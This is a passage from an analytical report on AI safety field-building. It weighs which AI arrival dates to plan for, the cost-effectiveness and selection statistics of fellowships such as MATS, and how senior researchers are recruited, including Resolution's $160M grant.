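There are other reasons to plan for both later and earlier arrival. With more time, the field would understand its problems better. If progress were slower after automation, there might also be a long period in which donors could hire AI systems to do safety research. But governments and other institutions would also have longer to deal with the danger, which would leave less for anyone else to do. The safety community would probably lose influence too, because many of its members work at or with today's leading AI companies, which a Chinese company or a government project might replace.

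MacAskill and Taylor think earlier discussions missed another factor, which is how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator would then control the world anyway. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives a formula for the benefit of an action within one scenario:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

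P is the chance of avoiding a takeover. K is the value of the future without a takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript b marks the baseline, and x marks the result of the action. The first term, which the authors call takeover impact, is the benefit of making a takeover less likely. The second, which they call trajectory impact, is the benefit of improving the future that follows if there is no takeover, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI.

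To estimate K_b, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure. Each guess is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on the world having avoided the failures in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| Chance of avoiding | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
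| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people in power with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Failure to reflect on values or to reconcile different ones | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (product)** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035. Avoiding a takeover in the 2035 scenario is worth 1.29 times as much as in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. If the 2027 scenario has a probability of 0.25 and the 2035 scenario 0.5, the 2027 reduction would have to be twice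 as large, about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

These ratios are weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor say that the danger of extreme concentration of power is what most lowers the value of the 2027 scenario, but the first row improves by only 5–8% between 2027 and 2035. Most of the difference comes from the third and fourth rows, although the third does include less extreme concentration of power, in the hands of perhaps 100 people. Taylor calls her numbers in those two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of the fourth. Both also say that on another day they could easily have put the highest value on the 2027 scenario. Their general point is that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what would happen next. They consider this more important than the calculation, and it is also more reliable.

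Their advice depends on the kind of work. They think work to prevent a takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to focus on the early end, and donors on the later end, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years. They suggest that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for arrival more than ten years away, mainly because the world is more likely to have avoided a takeover if AI arrives that late.

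The advice to donors fits very large donors best. Someone with $100,000 can spend it quickly, and grantmaking.ai left dozens of endorsed projects unfunded in July 2026. Focusing on 2035 doesn't necessarily mean delaying donations, since some preparations for that date have to start now.

### How far to lean

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney weighs similar considerations and leans somewhat towards planning for early arrival. He suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, that date is shortly after the presidential term ends in January 2029. Ord has a median of 2038 and gives roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so his 30th percentile lies between 2031 and 2038. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic and offers no calculation for choosing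 30 rather than 20 or 40.

One of his arguments is that people can switch more easily from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. Another depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, so two people with identical timelines can reach opposite conclusions. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger may lie in unusually early scenarios, where nobody has had time to prepare, and work should focus on those. If catastrophe is very likely, the early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, and work may achieve more in later ones where the outcome is still in doubt.

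Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger case for early arrival in a comment on Ord's essay. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones, more so than the reverse. If he is right, the early scenario needs less leverage than the simple rule implies. In the example, the early scenario has a probability of 0.25 and the middle one 0.5. If work aimed at the early scenario does half as much good in the middle one as work aimed there, and middle-scenario work does nothing if AI comes early, then the early-scenario work needs only equal leverage to break even, not twice as much. Its expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as for middle-scenario work.

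Whether work carries over like this depends on the project. A method for catching deceptive AI systems might still be useful in 2035, but a policy campaign built around today's officials and leading companies probably would not. Ord adds that people who talk as if AI were certain to arrive soon may lose credibility if it comes late. Greenblatt did take seriously one counterargument, close to MacAskill and Taylor's view, that much more work may need to go into improving the future beyond preventing a takeover, and that this work may have more leverage if AI arrives later. He disagreed with both claims but said he was very uncertain.

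### What to believe, what to prepare for and what one can affect

Arguments about timelines often confuse when transformative AI is likely to arrive with which arrival dates deserve preparation. Only evidence about AI progress can answer the first question, so the importance of preparing for 2028 does not make arrival in 2028 more likely. The answer to the second depends on leverage as well as probability. Someone who follows Delaney's rule may prepare for 2029 while thinking that AI will probably come later. They should say that they expect it later, because otherwise listeners will take the plan for a prediction.

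The third question is which scenarios a particular person can affect. Delaney points out that a researcher at a leading AI company and a high-school student should prepare for different dates even if their forecasts are identical. The researcher may be able to change the company's safety measures this year, while the student will have far more influence in ten years. In 2020, Kokotajlo posted the question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* online. One respondent expected to have little influence if AI came very soon, and so concentrated on timelines longer than four years.

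Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its value. If the deadline were instead the arrival of AI that can replace software engineers, a book begun in late 2026 would keep only 20–40% of its value under Halstead's forecast. The book could still be the best choice for a gifted writer with no good short-term option. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time after considering them.

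### The field's portfolio and one person's choice

Cotton-Barratt, Ord and Delaney all think the field as a whole should prepare for several arrival dates at once. But individuals do not have to divide their own time the way the field does. Suppose the early and middle scenarios deserve equal effort, and a field of 1,000 people has 700 working on the early scenario and 300 on the middle one. On the logarithmic curve, the next person does 700/300, or about 2.3 times, as much good by joining the 300, so they should do that unless they are more than 2.3 times as good at work on the early scenario. If they split their time equally between the two, they would achieve less and might never become expert in either.

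This reasoning is hard to apply because nobody seems to have counted how much work goes into each scenario. In *Propose a debate topic*, a thread that Tremlett (2026) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord wrote that the community's preparation for early arrival was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet". He is more cautious in his essay, where he acknowledges that the full portfolio is hard to know. One reader of the essay disagreed, saying that almost no research on problems other than alignment addresses how to solve them on short timelines. Ord and this reader may both be right about different parts of the field.

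The same logic applies to donors. In the thread that Tremlett opened, Robi Rahman argued that donors as a group may need a diversified portfolio, but that an individual who splits donations between causes reduces their impact. Another participant replied that a donor might divide the money between competing moral views, though that reason has little to do with AI timelines. Rahman's argument works for a donor whose gifts are too small to change how much good the next dollar does, but not for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving, which would soon run through the best projects if it prepared for only one date. Coefficient therefore has to spread its grants across scenarios, while smaller donors can look for whatever it has missed.

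## Training programmes for new researchers

Most new AI safety researchers enter the field through a series of short programmes. A typical newcomer joins a university group or takes an introductory course, wins a place on a fellowship, continues their fellowship project with an extension or a grant, and then looks for a job. The introductory courses reach thousands of people. The fellowships reject most applicants and spend tens of thousands of dollars on each person they accept, so the number who would have entered the field anyway matters to funders.

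### From first course to first job

Students run the university groups with help from Kairos, which had only three employees until spring 2026. An ambitious group can still be expensive. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), a model for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), assumes a budget of $350,000 for an intensive group at a top university.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course, which participants take in small groups over six days or six weeks. They survey the main open problems in alignment, interpretability, evaluations and control, and work out where their skills might fit. BlueDot Impact taught 400 people in its first AI safety course in 2022 and says it had trained more than 10,000 by 2026. ML4Good runs nine-day bootcamps for about 20 people, who have usually already taken such a course or joined a local group. *Widening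 AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time technical programme for people who can't leave a job or a degree.

The next stage is a fellowship. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known fellowships, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Mentors often come from AI companies or safety nonprofits. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and in 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year. Mentors also compete for places. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80, so it consulted experts on which research directions to support.

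Other fellowships last longer. Astra, which the research centre Constellation runs in Berkeley, lasts about six months, according to *Programs Directory*. OpenAI's pilot fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Anthropic also has a fellowship, whose fellows have found, for example, that a model trained on number sequences produced by another model can acquire that model's preference for owls. Zurek counted 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year.

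Ten weeks is short for a research project, and some MATS fellows stay on for an extension. In 2024, 36 did, working in London, in Berkeley or remotely. By MATS's count, 75% published something (a paper, a forum post or code), and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within about five months. A third were doing independent research, which needs its own funding.

Employers make the final selection. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they trust. A fellowship can provide both. But employers said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Some suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them screen four or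 five times as many people but produce less research.

### Acceptance rates and lost candidates

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These rates come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time. They are consistent with figures from Pivotal, a research fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants and gives a range of 1–5% for similar programmes.

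An applicant's chance of getting into at least one fellowship is higher than these rates, because people apply to several. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, producing the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates expected in 2026 would take about 75,000 applications. If each applicant sent five, there would be about 15,000 applicants, and roughly 15% of them would get a place.

MATS accepted 5.7% of applicants in summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, describes the selection procedure, and a companion page, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, has the numbers.

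| Stage | Who decides | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Application | | 2,203 |
| Basic screen | Language model | 1,991 |
| Scoring of research, technical and soft skills | Language model, using set criteria | 804 |
| Invitation to a work test or interview | Mentors | 519 |
| Ranking | Mentors | 189 |
| Offer | Mentors, through their rankings | 126 |

The heavy use of a language model may be unusual. Zurek heard that staff at these programmes tend not to trust AI to review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches.

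Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on an application to MATS and didn't get an offer. The general form took four hours, questions from particular mentors took 13, and tests took five. If every summer applicant spent four hours on the form, and the 804 who reached the mentors spent another 13 on the mentors' questions, the total was about 19,000 hours, or roughly 150 hours per offer.

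*C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications to MATS with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. (The accompanying text says less than 25%, which doesn't match the second and third figures.) These percentages are imprecise because each cohort in the comparison had only 55 to 67 fellows. They also cover only admitted applicants, who are more alike than the whole pool, so MATS may be better at telling strong applicants from weak ones than the figures suggest.

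When places are scarce, even a fairly good assessment turns away many of the best applicants. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and their application scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well they would do. If both are normally distributed, about 24 of the 100 best applicants get in, compared with about five in a lottery. Adding another 100 places would admit about 15 more of the best 100, although the additional fellows would be weaker on average.

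Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. That can make sense if a weak fellow's work isn't worth the mentor's time. Given the numbers above, though, a programme with spare places is probably rejecting some excellent people. Location excludes others. A reader of Zurek's review pointed out that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants from elsewhere are for technical people.

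Better tests may help less than hoped. In three cohorts, scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. *MATS fellow selection* recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The correlation may be weak partly because few people with low scores became fellows, so mentors rarely saw how such people would do. In the same analysis, average ratings hardly changed over four cohorts, despite changes in the selection process.

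Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them pass the early stages. Programmes could encourage rejected candidates to reapply. Zurek suggests telling those who narrowly missed a place how close they came, and letting them skip the first round at similar programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities.

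### What happens to alumni

According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded AI safety organisations. The 80% figure is MATS's own count, with no comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

A survey that MATS sent to alumni in 2025 shows that even counting them is difficult. It received 123 responses, while The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* put the total number of alumni at 446 in January 2026. In the table in *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, between 83% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS's own figure is lower, at 80%, probably because successful alumni were more likely to reply to the survey. In the same table, at least half of the respondents from each cohort, and all of those from the most recent one, worked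 at a leading AI company, so the two categories must overlap or contain errors.

Even a perfect count would not measure counterfactual impact. MATS selects a small minority of applicants, and its mentors favour people with references from AI safety organisations, so many fellows might have found work in the field without it. Kidd, who helps lead MATS, replied to this objection in an online comment that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options. He thinks that without the programme, junior researchers would realistically have to apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. He agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

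MATS could test his claim by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, such as the 63 it put on a waiting list in summer 2026. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* describes fine distinctions among the top fifth as "largely guesswork", which suggests that applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer are similar. Suppose that two years later 80% of the 126 people with offers worked in AI safety, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list. MATS would then appear to have raised the chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If some people on the waiting list got into other fellowships, the comparison would measure only MATS's advantage over those programmes.

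In the survey, 32 alumni said MATS gave them better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the research the field can do. A stronger CV may only change which good candidate gets a job, though it can also help the employer choose the better one.

Zurek doubts that much more than 80% of alumni across all fellowships stay in AI safety, and thinks the share may well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. She cites Chris Clay's estimate of around 80% for several technical and governance programmes, which Clay warned might be unreliable. Some programmes report outcomes other than retention. Anthropic says that more than 40% of its first fellows later joined the company full-time and more than 80% produced papers, but few other programmes can hire their own graduates on that scale. BlueDot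 Impact claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months, which could include much more than AI safety research.

Most of this evidence comes from the programmes themselves. An exception is Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a programme in which newcomers work on research projects. Arb estimated the share of participants who had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Assuming that nobody who ignored the survey had done so, the share was 1.6%, or 4 of 249 people. Arb considered 7.9% more reasonable and expected 5–10% for future camps. The first two estimates differ by a factor of about five, largely because little is known about the people who did not reply.

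### The cost of an additional researcher

Suppose a programme has a budget B and N participants. A share p of them go on to work in AI safety, and a share c of those would not have done so without the programme. Then:

cost per additional researcher = B / (N × p × c)

MATS's stipend and computing budget for ten weeks come to about $30,000 per fellow. If housing, meals, travel, staff and offices add another $20,000, which is a guess, a cohort of 120 costs $6 million. With MATS's 80% for p and an assumed 25% for c, the programme adds 24 researchers at $250,000 each. That cost falls to $125,000 if c is 50% and rises to $625,000 if c is 10%. Lowering p from 80% to 60% raises it only to $333,000, so the result depends less on p, which programmes publish, than on c, which they have not measured.

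This calculation leaves out fellows who would have entered the field anyway but who started sooner or did better work because of the programme. It also treats all researchers as equally productive. Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp costs about $30,000 per new researcher, far less than in the MATS example, but the two programmes may produce researchers of very different ability.

The 2023 model for CAIS tried to account for such differences. Its unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). Other work counts for more or less. A professor's year is worth ten times a scientist's, for example, and a doctoral student's a tenth. Over a career, one participant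 produces:

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) g(t) d(t) q(t) dt

Here s is the weight for the type of job and a is ability. The other terms change over time: h is the amount of research done, r the relevance of the topic, g productivity relative to its peak, d the discount for later work, and q the probability of still working in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

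*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a simple case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. With the programme they study adversarial robustness, and without it something irrelevant to safety. Ignoring discounts, each participant adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The full model gave these results:

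| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
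| One talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, a single scientist can produce 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) in one year because the scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability and to work on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One reader couldn't find the assumption about ability in the published code.

The results depend heavily on two other assumptions. The model counts research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work in a young subfield can attract many more researchers to it. At that rate, research eight years away is worth about a sixth as much as research today. The undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per million dollars before the model allowed for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving AI, and 340 afterwards. A different discount rate would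 change all the student programmes' scores but mostly leave their order intact, except that the student group comes first at very high rates, because some of its members are already doctoral students, and joint last at very low ones.

The relevance of research topics matters even more. Switching between two plausible opinions about which topics are useful could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of 1,000. The model also counts only technical research, so a course would get no credit for producing an excellent regulator.

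Many of the inputs were guesses by CAIS staff or people who ran programmes, often made "following a short moment of thought". The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the inputs for their programme. The model is therefore better for showing which guesses matter than for choosing between programmes. For example, if each new researcher in Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp went on to do ten QARYs of work, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per million dollars, about as many as the stipends. If the ten QARYs did not already include a discount, applying the 20% rate would reduce them to about 4.5 and the camp's score to about 150.

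### AI companies and the shortage of junior jobs

Some critics think training programmes supply AI companies with people who help make AI more powerful. A reader commenting on MATS's retrospective of its winter 2023–24 programme suggested that the programme's mentors, culture and selection might be producing fellows who disproportionately wanted to join the leading companies. The route can be direct, as when Anthropic hires its own fellows.

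Defenders can reply that safety teams need good people too. MATS's interviews indicate that the work of building safeguards into a commercial model can't be studied outside the companies. It also matters what a fellow would have done otherwise. Safety gains when an engineer who was going to work on AI capabilities joins a safety team instead, but probably loses when an academic enters the industry through a fellowship and later moves to capabilities work. The MATS survey can't show which happens more often, because it categorises alumni by employer and not by what they do there. Programmes could find out by asking alumni a year or two later what they work on.

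The other common objection is that fellowships produce more junior researchers than the field can employ. On McAleese's figures, this year's graduates alone would outnumber the whole field. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small personal project, found 69 advertised jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Supervisors are also scarce. Employers told MATS they expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

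The snapshot leaves out jobs at the leading AI companies, and many employers hire people they met through a fellowship without advertising the job. MATS also found that technical employers still wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Some alumni create jobs by founding organisations. The shortage of junior jobs is therefore less severe than the snapshot suggests, but it still exists.

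Zurek thinks new programmes would still be worthwhile if they aimed at more senior people or trained candidates for jobs that employers struggle to fill. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* wanted more paid programmes for non-researchers but did not know what they should look like.

An extra place on an ordinary research fellowship is worth less than the earlier calculation implies if the number of junior research jobs stays fixed. If a third of the 24 additional researchers take jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, and those candidates leave the field, the programme adds only 16 people and the cost of each rises from $250,000 to $375,000.

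## Recruiting experienced researchers and other senior staff

Junior research jobs are scarce partly because supervisors are scarce. A new researcher needs someone to help choose a question, check the experiments and decide when to abandon an idea. Employers told MATS in interviews in late 2025 that a senior researcher can supervise only a few people before quality suffers.

### The supervision limit

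Suppose guiding one junior researcher takes five hours a week, and a senior researcher can spare 15. A group with four senior researchers then has room for 12 juniors. If a donor doubled the group's budget, the group could afford about 16 more people but would have nobody to supervise them. Hiring a fifth senior researcher would make room for three more juniors, while losing one of the original four would leave three juniors without a supervisor.

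The real ratio varies. In comments on their earlier talent study for MATS, published in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a pseudonym) suggested that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more researchers and deserves credit for about half of the team's output, which makes a manager worth 2.5 to 5 ordinary employees. This assumes that the organisation couldn't have hired those researchers without the manager, and that it can find them once the manager arrives.

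Rich organisations run into the same limit. In another comment, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the team's most important vacancy because a shortage was likely to limit its growth. At a few large organisations, MATS found instead that internal headcount rules prevented hiring even though teams had capacity to grow. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, still planned to expand quickly. It raised more than $30 million in 2025 and intended to grow from 15 researchers to over 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). To do that well, it would need either many senior recruits or supervisors with time to spare.

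The limit also depends on how an organisation divides the work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and Google DeepMind has separated people managers from research leads. If a manager took over three of the five weekly hours in the example, each senior researcher could guide seven juniors instead of three.

AI tools may not help juniors much. MATS heard that experienced engineers get far more out of coding agents because they notice and fix poorly designed code. Junior engineers often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. A senior researcher with good agents may therefore produce more without being able to take on more juniors.

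When supervision is scarce, a poor hire uses up time that other recruits need. In the example, a recruit who turns out to need ten hours a week takes up two places. Employers therefore rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Ordinary academic references help them little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". But an experienced person from another field rarely has a reference from a well-known safety researcher, so this caution makes it harder to recruit new supervisors, even as it protects the time of existing ones.

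### What employers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

Both talent studies summarise impressions from interviews and don't count vacancies, and both sort people into three roles. The 2024 study used 31 interviews and left out governance organisations for lack of information about them. John Teichman's 23 interviews for the later study were mostly about technical work.

| Role | What the person does | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
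|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly on an established research agenda | First choice of AI companies' safety teams and of small groups | Still strong, but employers expect AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Develops new ideas and agendas that link theory to experiments | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
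| Amplifier | Manages people and projects, and communicates results | First choice of groups with 10–30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

The clearest change is in the demand for Connectors. In 2024, most small groups had formed around one Connector's vision and did not want a second. By late 2025, employers expected AI to do more of the day-to-day experimental work, leaving people to decide what to investigate. However, MATS interviewed different samples for the studies and reported few exact counts, so some of the change may come from whom it asked. Existing employers are also a poor guide to the demand for Connectors, because the organisations most likely to need one don't exist yet. One reader of the 2024 study compared asking employers about Connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

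The forecasts deserve less weight than the descriptions of current hiring. yams and colleagues found that predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

The 2024 study began as a test of the common claim that a lack of research leaders holds the field back, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The shortage mostly affected mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed a people manager more than someone with better ideas. Several employers said that candidates seldom had both research vision and a willingness to compromise, and they preferred those who could compromise. Kidd drew a similar lesson on the podcast Into AI Safety, where he said that Amplifiers offered the easiest gains in field-building.

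The later study ends with six recommendations. Two of them, longer evaluations and four-week hiring trials, concern how employers test candidates. MATS also suggests that:

- mentors write structured assessments of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence
- technical fellows practise on large shared codebases like those at AI companies
- governance fellows work inside congressional offices, agencies or think tanks
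- all fellows learn more about forecasting, the economics of computing power and the main threats from AI.

These would make juniors easier to judge and quicker to train, so each supervisor could take on more of them, but they would do little to bring in new supervisors. MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter to employers. The finding that supervisors are scarce doesn't obviously serve that interest, because MATS mostly trains juniors.

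### Ways in for experienced researchers

AI companies can hire experienced researchers directly. MATS distinguishes two kinds of safety work at these companies. Researchers test new ideas, while implementation teams build the successful ones into commercial models without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. The companies fill implementation jobs mainly from their own engineers, who already know the systems. An outsider has a better chance in research, especially with a specific skill such as evaluating language models. There are no good public figures on how many senior people enter this way.

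A visiting position is a smaller commitment, since an academic spends a summer or a sabbatical with a safety group and keeps the university job. Workshops take only a few days. FAR.AI planned to increase its Alignment Workshops from two a year to three and to add more specialised events for people from industry, academia and government. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI's events have brought together thousands of researchers and policymakers. It would be more useful to know how many participants later changed what they work on, but there seems to be no public estimate for either workshops or visiting positions.

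Grants let academics change topic without changing employer. They also bring in people who already know how to supervise, often with a team of doctoral students. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds research. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13.

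Grants can be worth up to £1 million. Recipients also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. The fund has £27 million, and its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. If the first round used the whole sum, the 60 recipients got an average of £450,000 each. The institute awarded the grants in February 2026, too recently for the research to show whether they were worth it. For now, a better test would be to ask the recipients what they would have worked on without the money.

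The UK government promised a second round of the programme in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But UK AISI now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Career advisers work with people who have no obvious route into the field. Successif has held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, but these figures don't show how many found jobs. High Impact Professionals, which is not specific to AI safety, estimates that in 2025 it supported more than 50 career changes and about 70 new pledges to give to charity. It values the counterfactual impact at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times some measure of cost. If that measure is its total spending, it spent about $154,000, or roughly $3,000 per career change even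 if all of it went to career changes. That would be far less than the $250,000 per additional researcher in the MATS example. But the estimate is the organisation's own, and some of these people would probably have changed careers without help.

### Money for a known leader: Resolution

Funders can also give an established researcher enough money to start an institute and recruit colleagues, as Coefficient Giving has done twice in 2026. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a first grant of $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. In the other case, it gave $160 million to Resolution. A similar institute, RESI, relies on the reputations of established cryptographers and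 aims to develop AI designs whose safety researchers can analyse in advance.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, founded Resolution. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. His senior colleague Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, use AI to speed up the research, and check the theory with experiments. It hopes that at least one approach will give people good reason to trust a very capable AI before anyone trains it.

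According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. This split makes sense given the supervision limit, because the funder doesn't have to pay for growth Resolution can't manage. Approval took six weeks. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the public announcement to early July, about a month after the organisation's launch.

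The announcement doesn't specify how long the grant lasts, so the cost per person is hard to work out. If the first $108 million lasted three years and the staff averaged 50, the cost would be $720,000 per person per year. Much of that would go on computing power, including fees for using AI models. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. By August it had nearly 30, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

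It is unclear how many of these people are new to the field. The first staff came largely from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit that has since merged into Resolution. If, say, 25 of the first 30 already worked on alignment, the grant has so far added five people to the field. The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, and losing several members can't have made another round easier, though that may not be why none is likely this year.

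Irving and his colleagues argue that people who already work on alignment will achieve more together. Separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence arrives in a few years. A large organisation can also share the cost of security and engineering among many projects. These reasons for the merger are plausible, but Resolution is too young to have tested them, and its founders accept that all of their research bets could fail.

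Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced founders by recruiting people who could start other organisations. Its founders want to make up for this by publishing openly, supporting smaller groups and perhaps giving some of them grants. The $160 million has solved Resolution's own funding problem, but the supply of experienced researchers will grow only if Resolution attracts people from outside alignment or its staff later train others.

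### Pay, status and access to models

Pay is the easiest barrier for donors to lower. Resolution pays well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities but does not match the shares that AI companies offer, which can be worth far more than a salary. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. These add senior staff to the field if they attract people from outside it or from non-safety departments at AI companies, but if safety nonprofits only outbid each other, the field pays more for the same number of staff.

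Money does less to make up for lost status. A professor who leaves for a safety nonprofit may give up tenure, students and a recognised title. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths. Their work often appears as reports and forum posts, which may count for little if the professor later wants to return to a university. One advantage of academic grants and visiting positions is that professors can keep their university posts. Concern about status also helps to explain why Resolution and RESI advertise their founders' scientific reputations, since a mathematician may follow Irving or Murfet to an institute that was unknown a year ago.

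Lack of access to the best AI models may become the hardest barrier for people outside the AI companies. Resolution expects some of the most capable models to stay unavailable to the public for long periods, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with independent groups that lack strong security. Two security specialists would make up 20% of the staff at a ten-person group, but only 2.5% at an 80-person group. Small groups may therefore have to share facilities, work inside a larger organisation or choose research that doesn't need the newest models.

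### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

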